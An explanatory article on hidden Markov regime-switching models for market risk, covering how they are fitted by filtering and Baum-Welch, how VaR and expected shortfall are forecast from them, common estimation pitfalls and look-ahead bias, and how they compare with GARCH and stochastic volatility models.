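# Regime-switching models for financial risk: how hidden market regimes are fitted, and what goes wrong when the model is misspecified

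## Market volatility, tail risk and the idea of a hidden regime

A regime-switching model describes a market that moves between a few conditions, such as calm and turbulent, each with its own spread of daily gains and losses. Analysts can't observe the current condition, so they infer it from prices. Banks, funds, insurers and researchers use these models to forecast how widely prices will swing and how large the rare losses will be. The models are appealing because market data has two patterns that a normal distribution misses. Days of large price moves come in bunches, and extreme days occur far more often than the distribution predicts.

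### Returns, heavy tails and clustering

The return on an asset is the proportional change in its price over a period, which in risk work is usually a day. Most researchers use the logarithmic return,

rₜ = ln(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁),

where Pₜ is the price on day t. For small moves it nearly equals the percentage change (a fall from 100 to 99 is a log return of −1.005%), and the log returns of successive days add up to the log return of the whole period. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. People use the word both for the standard deviation over decades of data and for the one that holds this week, and much of risk forecasting concerns the gap between the two.

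The S&P 500 is an index of 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. Between January 1990 and June 2025, its daily return averaged 0.032% with a standard deviation of 1.14%, according to Financial Risk Forecasting's online textbook chapter *Descriptive statistics*. The daily mean is so small relative to the standard deviation that risk calculations often set it to zero.

The same chapter gives a kurtosis of 13.8. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a return's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power means that a few extreme days can dominate the result. Every normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its standard deviation. (Some works subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis".) A distribution has heavy tails if it gives extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Share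 returns have very heavy tails. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, found that, in the index's daily losses from 1961 to 2022, the probability of losing more than x falls roughly in proportion to x raised to a power between −2.7 and −2.9. At that rate, days with a loss above 6% are about seven times rarer than days with a loss above 3%. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.14%, they would be about 60,000 times rarer.

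Volatility clustering is the tendency of large moves to follow large moves, in either direction, and of small moves to follow small ones. It hardly shows in the returns themselves, because the sign of today's return does little to predict tomorrow's, but it does show in squared or absolute returns, which drop the sign. The test statistics in the Financial Risk Forecasting chapter imply a correlation between one day and the next of about 0.08 in magnitude for returns and about 0.31 for squared returns. The correlation also fades slowly. For the S&P 500 from 2008 to 2018, *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (2019) reports a correlation between absolute returns of 0.33 for days ten trading days apart and 0.14 for days a hundred apart. Kiriliouk and Zhou estimate that the worst losses also arrive in clusters, of four to six on average. Some of the dependence remained even after they thinned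 the data so that no two of the retained extremes fell within a trading month of each other.

Economists call such regularities stylised facts, and Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, listed the ones that most later work uses. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, tested eleven of them on data going back to 1871 and found support for seven, including heavy tails, volatility clustering and the slow decay of autocorrelation in absolute returns. They found that returns themselves were uncorrelated over time in traditional markets but not in cryptocurrencies.

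### Two measures of a rare loss

Write L = −r for the loss on a portfolio over a stated horizon. Value-at-Risk (VaR) at probability p is the loss that the portfolio should exceed only with that probability:

VaR(p) = the smallest v for which P(L > v) ≤ p.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the occasions when the loss does exceed the VaR:

ES(p) = E(L | L > VaR(p)).

The Basel Framework, the international rules for bank capital, ties the capital a bank holds against market losses to measures of this kind. To see how the two measures differ, suppose two portfolios have each traded for 100 days, and these were their six worst losses.

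| Loss, by rank | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 3.2% | 11.0% |
| 2nd | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 3rd | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 4th | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 5th | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 6th | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **VaR at 5%** | **2.0%** | **2.0%** |
| **ES at 5%** | **2.64%** | **5.30%** |

Each portfolio lost more than 2.0% on exactly five of the hundred days, so the two have the same VaR. ES is the average loss on those five days, and portfolio B's is twice portfolio A's. VaR depends on how often losses pass a threshold, while ES also depends on how far they exceed it. The distinction hardly matters for a normal distribution with zero mean, where the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 1% ES is 2.67. The gap widens when the distribution has heavy tails.

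Either measure can describe a day picked at random from the long run or tomorrow, given everything known today, and a regime model yields both versions. Kiriliouk and Zhou match the long-run version to capital rules, which need a stable figure that covers all economic conditions, and the day-by-day version to a firm's own monitoring.

### From a Markov chain to a hidden one

A Markov chain is a process that steps from state to state, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state, not on earlier states or on how long the process has stayed in the present one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities. The matrix below is for the two-regime example, a simple model of a share index with one step per trading day.

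| Today | Tomorrow calm | Tomorrow turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Turbulent | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The figures on the diagonal, 0.99 and 0.96, measure the persistence of each regime, meaning its tendency to continue.

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the state of the chain is the day's regime, and an observer sees only the returns. The regime determines the distribution of that day's return, called the emission distribution. In the two-regime example, both emission distributions are normal with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 0.7% in the calm regime and 2.0% in the turbulent one. A single return can be poor evidence of the regime. A fall of 1% is ordinary in both regimes, so observing one raises the probability that the day was calm only from 80% to 82%. After a fall of 3%, however, the probability that the day was turbulent is 99.6%.

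A regime is a statistical grouping of days whose returns look as if they came from the same distribution. The definition does not depend on recessions, crises or the direction of prices. In the two-regime example, the turbulent regime has a mean return of zero and includes violent rallies as well as crashes. An index that falls by 0.1% a day for 225 days loses a fifth of its value, the usual threshold for a bear market, yet all of those days could belong to the calm regime.

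In practice, volatile regimes and falling markets overlap considerably. Ang and Bekaert (2003), in *How do Regimes Affect Asset Allocation?*, found that international share returns go through episodes of high volatility and unusually high correlation that coincide with bear markets. But researchers tend to give fitted regimes names that imply more than the estimates support. *libhmm* (2026), which presents a software library for these models, reports a three-regime fit to S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2022 and labels the most volatile regime "bearish". The mean return in that regime is negative, at −0.19% a day, but the standard deviation works out at about 2.8%, so on the fitted figures the index rises on roughly 47% of "bearish" days. *ASRI* (2026), which builds an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets, is more careful. It treats labels such as "Low Risk" and "Crisis" as an interpretation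 of the index's movements and explicitly claims no evidence of sharply separate processes behind them.

### From business cycles to market risk

The components of regime-switching models predate their use in finance. Gundersen, Bacri and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Asymmetric Dependency Structures in Financial Markets*, place the first applications of hidden Markov models (HMMs) in speech recognition, citing work from 1966, and list a 1958 paper by Richard Quandt among the economic forerunners. Hamilton (1989) introduced the version that economists took up, in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. Hamilton let the parameters of a growth model follow an unobserved Markov chain and fitted the model to postwar US national output. The estimates showed recurrent shifts between positive and negative growth, which Hamilton proposed as an objective way to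 define and date recessions. They also showed that a typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output.

Regime-switching models were later applied to share prices. Mitra (2009), in *Regime Switching Volatility Calibration by the Baum-Welch Method*, treats a 2001 model by the actuary Mary Hardy as the typical case. In that model, the monthly log return is normally distributed, with a mean and variance that depend on the regime. The two-regime example is the same model with daily instead of monthly returns. Ang and Bekaert used regimes to divide money between shares, bonds and cash. *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* (2025) uses an HMM to sort the recent past into regimes, each with its own equation for forecasting volatility. Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026), in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, compute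 a VaR that changes as the model updates its estimate of the current regime. GARCH, which computes today's variance from yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return, is also used for this work.

### What two normal distributions can produce

The two means, two standard deviations and two staying probabilities determine the long-run behaviour of the two-regime example. The sojourn time is the number of consecutive days that the chain spends in a regime. Let m be its mean for the calm regime. Every visit lasts at least one day, and with probability 0.99 the chain is still calm the next day, when the expected remaining time is again m days. So m = 1 + 0.99m, which gives m = 100 days. The same reasoning gives a mean of 1/0.04 = 25 days for the turbulent regime.

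Over a long period, the chain must enter the turbulent regime as often as it leaves it. If c is the share of calm days, then 0.01c = 0.04(1 − c), so c is 80%. Mitra gives the general formula for two states: the share of one state is the probability of switching into it divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities.

Someone who pools all the returns and ignores the regimes sees a mixture, in which each normal distribution counts in proportion to its share of days. With returns in per cent, the variance of the mixture is

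0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 2.0² = 1.192,

and the standard deviation is its square root, 1.09%, close to the 1.14% of the S&P 500. The turbulent fifth of days supplies two-thirds of the variance. For a normal distribution with zero mean the average fourth power is three times the standard deviation to the fourth, so the kurtosis is

3 × (0.8 × 0.7⁴ + 0.2 × 2.0⁴) / 1.192² ≈ 7.2.

The mixture has heavy tails even though neither regime does. Its kurtosis is 3 times the ratio of the average squared variance to the square of the average variance. That ratio exceeds 1 whenever the variances differ, so any mixture of zero-mean normal distributions with unequal variances has a kurtosis above 3. This has a large effect on the probability of rare losses.

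| | Two-regime example, long run | Normal with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above 3% | 1 day in 75 | 1 day in 330 |
| Loss above 5% | about once in 3 years | about once in 1,700 years |
| VaR at 1% | 3.29% | 2.54% |
| ES at 1% | 4.13% | 2.91% |

A kurtosis of 7.2 is still well below the 13.8 in the index data, but kurtosis is an imprecise measure. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500, Alswaidan and colleagues report values equivalent to 10.7 for 2014 to 2023 (95% interval about 5 to 15) and 8.3 for January 2024 to April 2026 (about 4 to 11). Both intervals include 7.2. The mismatch is clearer in the far tail. In the two-regime example, losses above 6% are 50 times rarer than losses above 3%, and losses above 12% are more than a million times rarer than losses above 6%. The pattern that Kiriliouk and Zhou found implies a factor of about seven each time the loss threshold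 doubles. The example's large losses become rare so quickly because, far enough out, the mixture behaves like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.0%.

Volatility clusters in the two-regime example because the regimes persist. Returns are uncorrelated from day to day, since both means are zero and each return is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever came before. Their sizes are correlated, because a large move suggests that the market is in the turbulent regime, which is then likely to continue tomorrow. Alswaidan and colleagues give the general formula for the correlation between absolute returns. With two regimes, each extra day of separation multiplies that correlation by the sum of the two staying probabilities minus one, here 0.95. The correlation is 0.27 for adjacent days, 0.17 for days ten apart and 0.002 for days a hundred apart, where the S&P 500 showed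 0.14 in a decade that began with the financial crisis. For the model to match 0.14 with the same two standard deviations, both regimes would have to last about seven times as long, with calm spells averaging some 700 trading days.

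## Fitting a hidden regime model and forecasting risk from it

The two-regime example gave the parameters, but an analyst with real data must estimate them from the returns alone. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed returns most probable. Computing that probability is difficult because the regimes are hidden. It can be done with a recursion that also gives the probability of each regime today, which is the main input to a risk forecast.

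### The likelihood and the filter

Write a(i, j) for the probability of moving from regime i to regime j between one day and the next, and f(r | j) for the emission density of regime j, meaning the height of its distribution at a return of r. If the regimes s₁, s₂, …, sₙ behind n daily returns were visible, the likelihood would be one long product of transition probabilities and densities. Because they are hidden, the likelihood is the sum of that product over every path the regimes could have taken:

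L = Σ π(s₁) f(r₁ | s₁) × a(s₁, s₂) f(r₂ | s₂) × … × a(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) f(rₙ | sₙ),

where π(s₁) is the probability of the first day's regime. With K regimes the sum has Kⁿ terms. Alswaidan and colleagues fit their models to 2,516 trading days, for which two regimes already give a number of paths with 758 digits. Mitra points out that a recursion needs only about K²n operations, here some 10,000.

The recursion, which economists call the Hamilton filter, works through the sample one day at a time. Let wₜ₋₁(i) be yesterday's filtered probability of regime i, which is its probability given all returns through yesterday. The filter takes three steps each day.

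1. Predict: uₜ(j) = Σᵢ wₜ₋₁(i) a(i, j). This is the probability of regime j today, before today's return is known.
2. Weigh: multiply each uₜ(j) by f(rₜ | j), the density of today's return in that regime.
3. Normalise: divide by the total, cₜ = Σⱼ uₜ(j) f(rₜ | j), so that the new filtered probabilities wₜ(j) add up to one.

The total cₜ is the density that the model assigned to today's return using only earlier returns. The likelihood is the product of these totals, and its logarithm is their sum in logs:

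log L = Σₜ log cₜ.

Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the parameters that give the best one-day-ahead density forecasts over the sample, measured by log density. Software works with the logarithm because the likelihood itself shrinks exponentially with the length of the sample, as *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (2015) notes. In the two-regime example, with returns in per cent, a little over two years of daily data would bring the likelihood below the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can store at full precision.

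The filter needs a starting probability for each regime. Hamilton's choice, as Mitra describes it, is the regime's long-run share, which gives 80% and 20% in the example. The filter can also handle days with missing data. Gundersen and colleagues set every density to one on such a day, so the filtered probability equals the predicted one.

Suppose that in the two-regime example the filtered probability of turbulence is 1% one evening, about what a run of ordinary calm days produces. The next day the index falls 3%.

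| | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, evening before | 99% | 1% |
| Predicted for the day | 98.05% | 1.95% |
| Emission density at −3% | 0.0000585 | 0.0648 |
| Predicted × density | 0.0000574 | 0.00126 |
| **Filtered, after the fall** | **4.3%** | **95.7%** |

The density of a 3% fall is about 1,100 times higher in the turbulent regime than in the calm one, which outweighs the initial odds of 50 to 1 against turbulence. The result depends little on the filtered probability before the fall. If that had been 0.1% instead of 1%, the fall would still have raised it to 92%, because a calm market has a 1% chance of turning turbulent overnight and so the predicted probability can't drop below 1%.

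The filter is much slower to return to calm, because no single quiet day is strong evidence of it. The density ratio in favour of calm is largest for a return of exactly zero, where it is only 2.0/0.7, or about 2.9. If the five days after the fall all bring moves of 0.3%, the filtered probability of turbulence falls from 96% to 81%, 57%, 32%, 15% and then 6%.

### The backward pass and the Baum-Welch updates

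The filter uses the past only. To estimate parameters from a finished sample, an analyst also wants to use what came after each day. A second recursion runs from the last day to the first:

bₜ(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) f(rₜ₊₁ | j) bₜ₊₁(j), with bₙ(i) = 1.

Here bₜ(i) is the density of all the later returns, given that day t was in regime i. Multiplying the filtered probability wₜ(i) by bₜ(i), and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the smoothed probability gₜ(i), which draws on the whole sample. In the same way, the probability that the market was in regime i on day t and in regime j the day after is proportional to

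wₜ(i) a(i, j) f(rₜ₊₁ | j) bₜ₊₁(j).

In an example where a 3% fall is followed by five days of 0.3% moves, the backward pass, which takes later returns into account, cuts the probability that the day of the fall was turbulent from 96% to 61%. If returns within each regime are normally distributed, an isolated large loss in a calm market is very unlikely, but so are five such small moves in a row during a turbulent spell. The smoothed probability depends on how unlikely each explanation is relative to the other.

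The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which goes by the name Baum-Welch when the model is an HMM, turns these probabilities into new parameters. If the regimes were visible, estimation would be a matter of counting: the share of calm days followed by a turbulent day, the variance of returns on turbulent days, and so on. EM does the same with fractional counts. The day of the fall counts as 0.61 of a turbulent day and 0.39 of a calm one. For normal emissions the updates are

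a(i, j) ← Σ hₜ(i, j) / Σ gₜ(i), summing over all days but the last,

μⱼ ← Σ gₜ(j) rₜ / Σ gₜ(j),

σⱼ² ← Σ gₜ(j) (rₜ − μⱼ)² / Σ gₜ(j).

The algorithm then runs both passes again with the new parameters and repeats the cycle until the log-likelihood stops rising. A cycle never lowers the likelihood, and under regularity conditions the sequence converges to a local maximum, as *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator in seasonal hidden Markov models* (2018) explains. Alswaidan and colleagues stop when a cycle changes the log-likelihood by less than 0.0001. Their fits with few regimes took 15 to 25 cycles, and those with 18 regimes took 25 to 40. Heavy-tailed emissions change only the updates for the emission parameters.

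### Direct maximisation and Bayesian estimation

An analyst can also fit the model without EM by using a general-purpose optimiser to maximise log L, which the filter computes for any parameter values. Standard deviations must stay positive and probabilities between zero and one, which the analyst can ensure by optimising over log σ and the log-odds of each probability.

Researchers disagree about whether EM or direct maximisation is better, mostly on grounds of speed. According to *Mixture Hidden Markov Models for Sequence Data* (2017), EM gets close to an optimum quickly and then slows down. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* says that EM can seldom compete with modern optimisers. Gundersen and colleagues chose direct maximisation because it is easier to adapt to new models, but they say EM is more robust to poor starting values and mention a hybrid of the two. For a model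 as small as the two-regime example, the choice matters little, since both methods maximise the same likelihood function.

Bayesian estimation produces a distribution over parameter values instead of a single best set. This is useful because the parameters can be uncertain even with years of data. In 2,516 days, the two-regime example would enter the turbulent regime only about 20 times. Even if the regimes were visible, a 95% interval for the average length of a calm spell would run from roughly 70 to 180 days around a true value of 100. Because the regimes are hidden, the estimate is even less precise.

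Ardia, Bluteau and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting risk with Markov-switching GARCH models*, fit GARCH models with switching parameters. They multiply the likelihood by a prior and draw parameter sets from the result by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling. They discard the first 50,000 draws and keep every fiftieth of the next 50,000, which leaves 1,000 parameter sets. Most of their priors are very wide. The prior on the transition matrix is equivalent to adding one imaginary transition of each kind to the data. This small adjustment keeps the most probable values of the transition probabilities away from zero and one.

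### Where the fit goes wrong

The likelihood of an HMM usually has several peaks, and the starting point determines which one EM or a direct optimiser reaches. The standard precaution, which *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) describes, is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. *ASRI*, the cryptocurrency risk index, and *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026), which looks for the build-up of stress in exchange order books, both use ten random starts. If most of the ten runs end at the same likelihood, that suggests but does not prove that they have found the highest peak.

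Some starting points are predictably bad. *Hidden Markov Models Applied To Intraday Momentum Trading With Side Information* (2020) describes a "flat start", in which every regime has the mean and variance of the whole sample and all transitions are equally likely. The paper warns that EM may then end at an inferior peak. In fact, EM can't separate regimes that start exactly identical, because each regime receives the same share of every day in every update. A transition probability that starts at zero also stays at zero, because its fractional count is zero.

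Roughly grouping the data first gives better starting values. *Nonparametric estimation of multivariate hidden Markov models using tensor-product B-splines* (2023) proposes k-means clustering, which groups nearby observations and ignores their order in time. Alswaidan and colleagues sort the returns from lowest to highest, cut them into equal parts and start each regime from one part. This method suits models with three or more regimes. With two regimes, it would separate the falls from the rises, which have similar spreads. For a model of calm and turbulent days with mean returns near zero, sorting returns by size, regardless of sign, makes more sense.

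A more serious problem is that the fit with the highest likelihood may be useless. If one regime's mean equals the return on a particular day and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that return grows without limit. The other regime still accounts for the rest of the sample, so the likelihood has no upper bound. *Hidden Markov Models Applied To Intraday Momentum Trading With Side Information* reports regimes settling on a handful of data points in practice. Fixing the means at zero does not remove the problem entirely, because a regime can still collapse onto any day with an unchanged price. The problem also undermines the rule of keeping the best of ten runs, since a collapsed run may well have the highest likelihood.

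The usual ways to stop a regime's variance from shrinking towards zero are a prior that penalises tiny variances or a lower limit on the standard deviation. The limit has to be high enough to matter. Alswaidan and colleagues set it at 0.000001 on a scale where a daily return of 1% is 2.52. This prevents a division by zero, but a regime at that limit would still describe almost nothing except one day. It is safer to check how many days each regime accounts for and reject fits in which one has only a few. It also helps to check the share of time the fitted chain spends in each regime in the long run. In the three-regime fit in *ASRI*, these shares are roughly 0%, 71% and 29%, so forecasts for distant dates give one regime practically no weight.

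Regime labels are also arbitrary. Swapping "regime 1" and "regime 2", along with their parameters, leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a peak with K distinct regimes is one of K! equivalent peaks. This doesn't affect VaR, because its calculation sums over the regimes in any order. But averaging parameters over Bayesian draws can mix different regimes together, because regime 1 may be calm in some draws and turbulent in others. Ardia and colleagues avoid this by requiring the regimes to be ordered by variance.

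Refitting can also change what a regime represents, as Allain and Kogelbauer (2026) point out in *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation*. A regime that at first collected months of widening credit spreads may later collect months of rising commodity prices, and a portfolio chosen for a crisis would then be held during an inflation. Reordering the labels cannot fix this. Allain and Kogelbauer instead tie each of four regimes to an economic description and a few historical months, such as October 2008 for "Crisis", using fourteen months in all. In a test from 1990 to 2026, a simple allocation rule earned a Sharpe ratio (return above cash per unit of volatility) of 1.19 with this method and 0.98 when they fitted the regimes freely and matched them to names afterwards. The comparison somewhat favors the method because they picked the fourteen months in retrospect,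 although each month enters the estimation only after a year's delay.

### From regime probabilities to VaR and ES

The forecast starts with one more prediction step. If wₜ(i) are tonight's filtered probabilities, the probability of regime j tomorrow is

uₜ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ wₜ(i) a(i, j),

and the predictive distribution of tomorrow's return is the mixture of the emission distributions with these weights. For normal emissions with means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, the probability of a loss greater than v is

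P(L > v) = Σⱼ uₜ₊₁(j) Φ(−(v + μⱼ)/σⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. VaR at probability p is the v for which this equals p. There is no formula for it, but the probability falls steadily as v rises, so a computer finds the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. The VaRs of the calmest and the most turbulent regime are safe end points, since the VaR of the mixture always lies between them.

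ES is the integral of the losses beyond the VaR, divided by p. With v now standing for VaR(p), and φ for the standard normal density, it comes to

ES(p) = (1/p) Σⱼ uₜ₊₁(j) [σⱼ φ((v + μⱼ)/σⱼ) − μⱼ Φ(−(v + μⱼ)/σⱼ)].

When the means are zero, only the terms with σⱼ φ(v/σⱼ) remain. A Bayesian forecaster computes the mixture for every parameter draw, averages these distributions and then inverts the averaged distribution. Ardia and colleagues obtain their VaR this way.

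Averaging the VaRs of the regimes instead of doing the inversion can give a result that is far too low. With long-run weights of 80% and 20%, the average of the two 1% VaRs in the example is 2.2%, whereas the VaR of the mixture is 3.3%. The average is too low because it gives the turbulent regime a weight of only 20%, although most of the extreme losses come from that regime.

For the two-regime example, the forecasts on the evenings before and after the 3% fall are as follows.

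| | Evening before the fall | Evening after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turbulence next day | 2.0% | 91.9% |
| One-day VaR at 1% | 1.74% | 4.59% |
| One-day ES at 1% | 2.30% | 5.27% |
| Probability of losing more than 3% next day | 1 in 760 | 1 in 16 |

The fall was an exception, well beyond the 1.74% VaR in force that day. The forecast rose only afterwards, to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Even on the quiet evening, the small chance of turbulence accounted for 37% of the probability of an exception and raised the VaR above the 1.63% it would have been in a purely calm market.

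The forecasts also have hard limits, whatever the returns. In the example, the predicted probability of turbulence always stays between 1%, the chance of entering it from calm, and 96%, the chance of remaining in it. The one-day VaR therefore stays between 1.68% and 4.62%. Even a week of daily losses of 10% would leave it at 4.62% unless someone re-estimated the parameters.

Alswaidan and colleagues ran two tests that show how much daily updating contributes. Both used the same type of model, with 18 regimes and normal emissions, on the same 572 days of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A constant 5% VaR, taken from the model's long-run distribution, had 19 exceptions against an expected 28.6, and they clustered enough for a statistical test to reject independence. The VaR from the filter, which is updated daily, had 26 exceptions, close to the expected number, and the same test did not reject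 independence.

### Horizons longer than a day

To forecast the regime further ahead, one repeats the prediction step without any new returns to weigh:

uₜ₊ₕ(j) = Σᵢ uₜ₊ₕ₋₁(i) a(i, j).

In the two-regime example, the difference between the predicted probability of turbulence and its long-run share of 20% is multiplied by 0.95 each day, the same factor by which the correlation between absolute returns fades. The filtered probability of turbulence was 96% on the day of the fall, so the predicted probability for the tenth day after it is 65%. With the predicted regime probabilities as weights, the mixture formula gives the distribution of the return on that day alone.

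The total return over ten days is harder, because it depends on how many of the days are turbulent. With normal emissions there is still an exact answer. If k of the h days are turbulent, and the means are zero, the total return is normal with variance 4k + 0.49(h − k), in squared percentage points. The only missing piece is the probability of each k, and a recursion supplies it. Let qₕ(k, j) be the probability that k of the first h days were turbulent and that day h was in regime j. Then

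qₕ₊₁(k, turbulent) = Σⱼ qₕ(k − 1, j) a(j, turbulent),

qₕ₊₁(k, calm) = Σⱼ qₕ(k, j) a(j, calm).

The ten-day return is therefore a mixture of eleven normal distributions. Its 1% VaR rises from 6.6% on the evening before the fall to 13.8% on the evening after.

A common shortcut is to multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which is correct for independent normal returns with constant variance and zero mean. Here it gives 5.5% before the fall and 14.5% after it. The first figure is too low because the shortcut leaves out most of the risk that turbulence will begin during the ten days and last. TheHIGHER figure is too high because the turbulent market will probably calm down. The error before the fall is about a sixth of the correct figure and is the more dangerous one.

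The exact method fails when sums of returns no longer have a simple distribution. This happens with most heavy-tailed emissions, with MS-GARCH, where the variance depends on earlier returns as well as on the regime, and with portfolios containing options, whose value is not proportional to the price of the underlying asset. The forecaster then draws the current regime from the filtered probabilities, simulates a path of regimes and returns, adds up the returns, and repeats the process. Ardia and colleagues generate 25,000 paths for each forecast, of which 250 lie beyond the 1% VaR. With that many paths, the ten-day VaR of 13.8% would have a sampling error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the parameters.

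### Why past regime calls look better than live ones

Charts of fitted regimes usually show smoothed probabilities, which can look surprisingly accurate, with the turbulent regime starting just as a crisis breaks or even slightly before. A live forecast can use only filtered probabilities. Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, calls the two "not interchangeable", and *ASRI* uses smoothed probabilities to describe past episodes but recommends filtered ones for live use.

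The 3% fall shows how much the filtered and smoothed probabilities can differ. On the evening before the fall, the filtered probability of turbulence was 1%. Adding one observation, the fall itself, gives a smoothed probability of 47% for that same evening. The fall makes it almost certain that the market was turbulent that day, but the turbulence could have begun earlier or overnight. The prior probability that the market was already turbulent and stayed so was 0.01 × 0.96, and the prior probability that it was calm and switched overnight was 0.99 × 0.01. These are nearly equal, so the smoothed probability is close to one half.

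Suppose a researcher tests the model by putting these smoothed probabilities into the VaR formula. The forecast for the day of the fall rises from 1.74% to 4.0%, and the backtest no longer records an exception. Nobody could have made that forecast in advance, because it uses the loss it was meant to predict. Smoothing also makes false alarms look weaker than they were at the time. Once five quiet days have followed the fall, the smoothed probability for the day of the fall is down to 61%, although anyone using the model on the evening of the fall would have acted on 96%.

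This gap between filtered and smoothed probabilities would exist even with a good model and algorithm, because smoothing uses later data that no live method has. If the model is correct, tonight's filtered probability is the average of the smoothed probabilities that might emerge later, weighted by how likely each is. Later data moves the estimate away from that average, on the whole towards the truth, but smoothed probabilities can still point to the wrong regime. Gundersen and colleagues simulated 500 data sets of paired returns from two regimes, with standard deviations of 3 and 5. They used the full sample to assign each day to its more probable regime, and about 21% of the days were assigned to the wrong one. The regimes in the two-regime example are further apart and so easier to distinguish, but the same kind of error remains.

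An honest test needs filtered probabilities, but they are not enough. Lee stresses that even a filter that only runs forwards uses future information if its parameters are estimated from the whole period. A standard deviation for the turbulent regime estimated on data up to 2010 already reflects the crash of 2008, so a "live" forecast for 2007 that uses it relies on information no one had at the time. Allain and Kogelbauer similarly point out that in a full-sample fit, later observations affect which earlier months are grouped into the same regime.

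The remedy is to fit the model only on data from before each forecast, then use the filter to update the regime probabilities as new data arrive. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* refits once a day on the preceding 24 hours of data. Ardia and colleagues refit every ten days on a moving window of 1,500 daily returns, but update the risk forecast daily. Refitting every day gave similar results on a subset of shares. Regimes fitted on the full sample can still be used to explain forecast errors afterwards. In *Information Flow and Market Risk*, Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) use them to sort forecast errors into calm and volatile periods, but keep the labels out of the forecasts.

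## Regimes compared with other accounts of changing volatility

Several models without regimes also produce heavy tails and volatility clustering, so these features do not prove that a market has regimes. Regime-switching models and these alternatives differ mainly in how much a large loss raises the next day's risk forecast and how long the increase lasts.

### GARCH and stochastic volatility

Write Vₜ for the variance of the return on day t. GARCH, in its usual form with one lag and a mean return of zero, sets

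Vₜ = ω + α rₜ₋₁² + β Vₜ₋₁,

where ω, α and β are positive constants. Nothing in the model is hidden. Anyone with the parameters and the past returns can compute today's variance. A large return in either direction raises tomorrow's variance by α times its square, with no upper limit. The forecasts for later days then move back towards the long-run variance, ω/(1 − α − β), and the gap shrinks by the factor α + β each day. Econometricians call α + β the persistence of the model. It measures how long a shock lasts, whereas the persistence of a regime is a probability of staying put.

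A GARCH model can imitate the two-regime example closely. In both, the correlation between squared returns falls by a constant factor with each extra day between them, which is α + β in GARCH and 0.95 in the example. With returns in per cent, a GARCH model with ω = 0.0596, α = 0.115 and β = 0.835 reproduces the example's long-run variance exactly and its correlations between squared returns almost exactly, but its risk forecasts still differ from the example's.

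| One-day VaR at 1% | Two-regime example | Matched GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| After a long run of calm days | 1.74% | 1.95% |
| After a 3% fall that ends the run | 4.59% | 3.02% |
| After a 10% fall that ends the run | 4.62% | 8.11% |
| After the 3% fall and five moves of 0.3% | 2.23% | 2.25% |

In the regime model, a 3% fall takes the VaR almost to its ceiling, so a 10% fall raises it hardly any further. In GARCH, the VaR keeps rising with the size of the fall. After five quiet days the two forecasts are nearly equal again. An analyst could not distinguish these models using only the correlations of squared returns, but the kurtosis would help, since it is 7.2 in the regime model and 4.1 in the GARCH model.

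Stochastic volatility models give the variance a source of randomness of its own. The standard version is

ln Vₜ = μ + φ (ln Vₜ₋₁ − μ) + ηₜ,

where ηₜ is a random shock separate from the one that moves the price. Volatility can rise on a day when the price barely moves, and a freak return need not mean that volatility has changed at all. A shock to the log variance fades by the factor φ each day. As with a hidden regime, a forecaster must infer the current variance from returns. But the variance can take any positive value, so the sums in the filter become integrals with no exact solution, and researchers usually resort to simulation. An HMM with zero means is a stochastic volatility model whose variance has only K possible values.

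### Long memory, a single break and the multifractal model

In GARCH and in the standard stochastic volatility model, shocks fade geometrically. In a long-memory model they fade as a power of the elapsed time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. One version makes the log variance a weighted sum of all past shocks,

ln Vₜ = μ + Σₖ ψₖ ηₜ₋ₖ,

with weights ψₖ that shrink roughly as k^(d−1). The correlation between days h apart then shrinks as h^(2d−1), where d lies between 0 and ½ and a larger d means a longer memory.

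In S&P 500 data from 2008 to 2018, the correlation between absolute returns was 0.33 for days ten apart and 0.14 for days a hundred apart. A power law with d of about 0.31 fits both figures, and so does a geometric decline of just under 1% a day. The two curves separate only at longer gaps. At 250 days the power law gives 0.10 and the geometric decline gives 0.03, and measuring a difference that small takes many years of data.

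A structural break is a permanent change in the variance Vₜ from A to B at some date. Shocks before or after that date have no lasting effect on the variance. A model with one such break is a two-regime model in which the second regime has a staying probability of one. An analyst who believes in the break discards the earlier data and assigns no probability to the old conditions returning. Klaassen (2002), in *Improving GARCH Volatility Forecasts with Regime-Switching GARCH*, calls writing such shifts into a model by hand "rather ad hoc" and uses a Markov chain to generate them instead.

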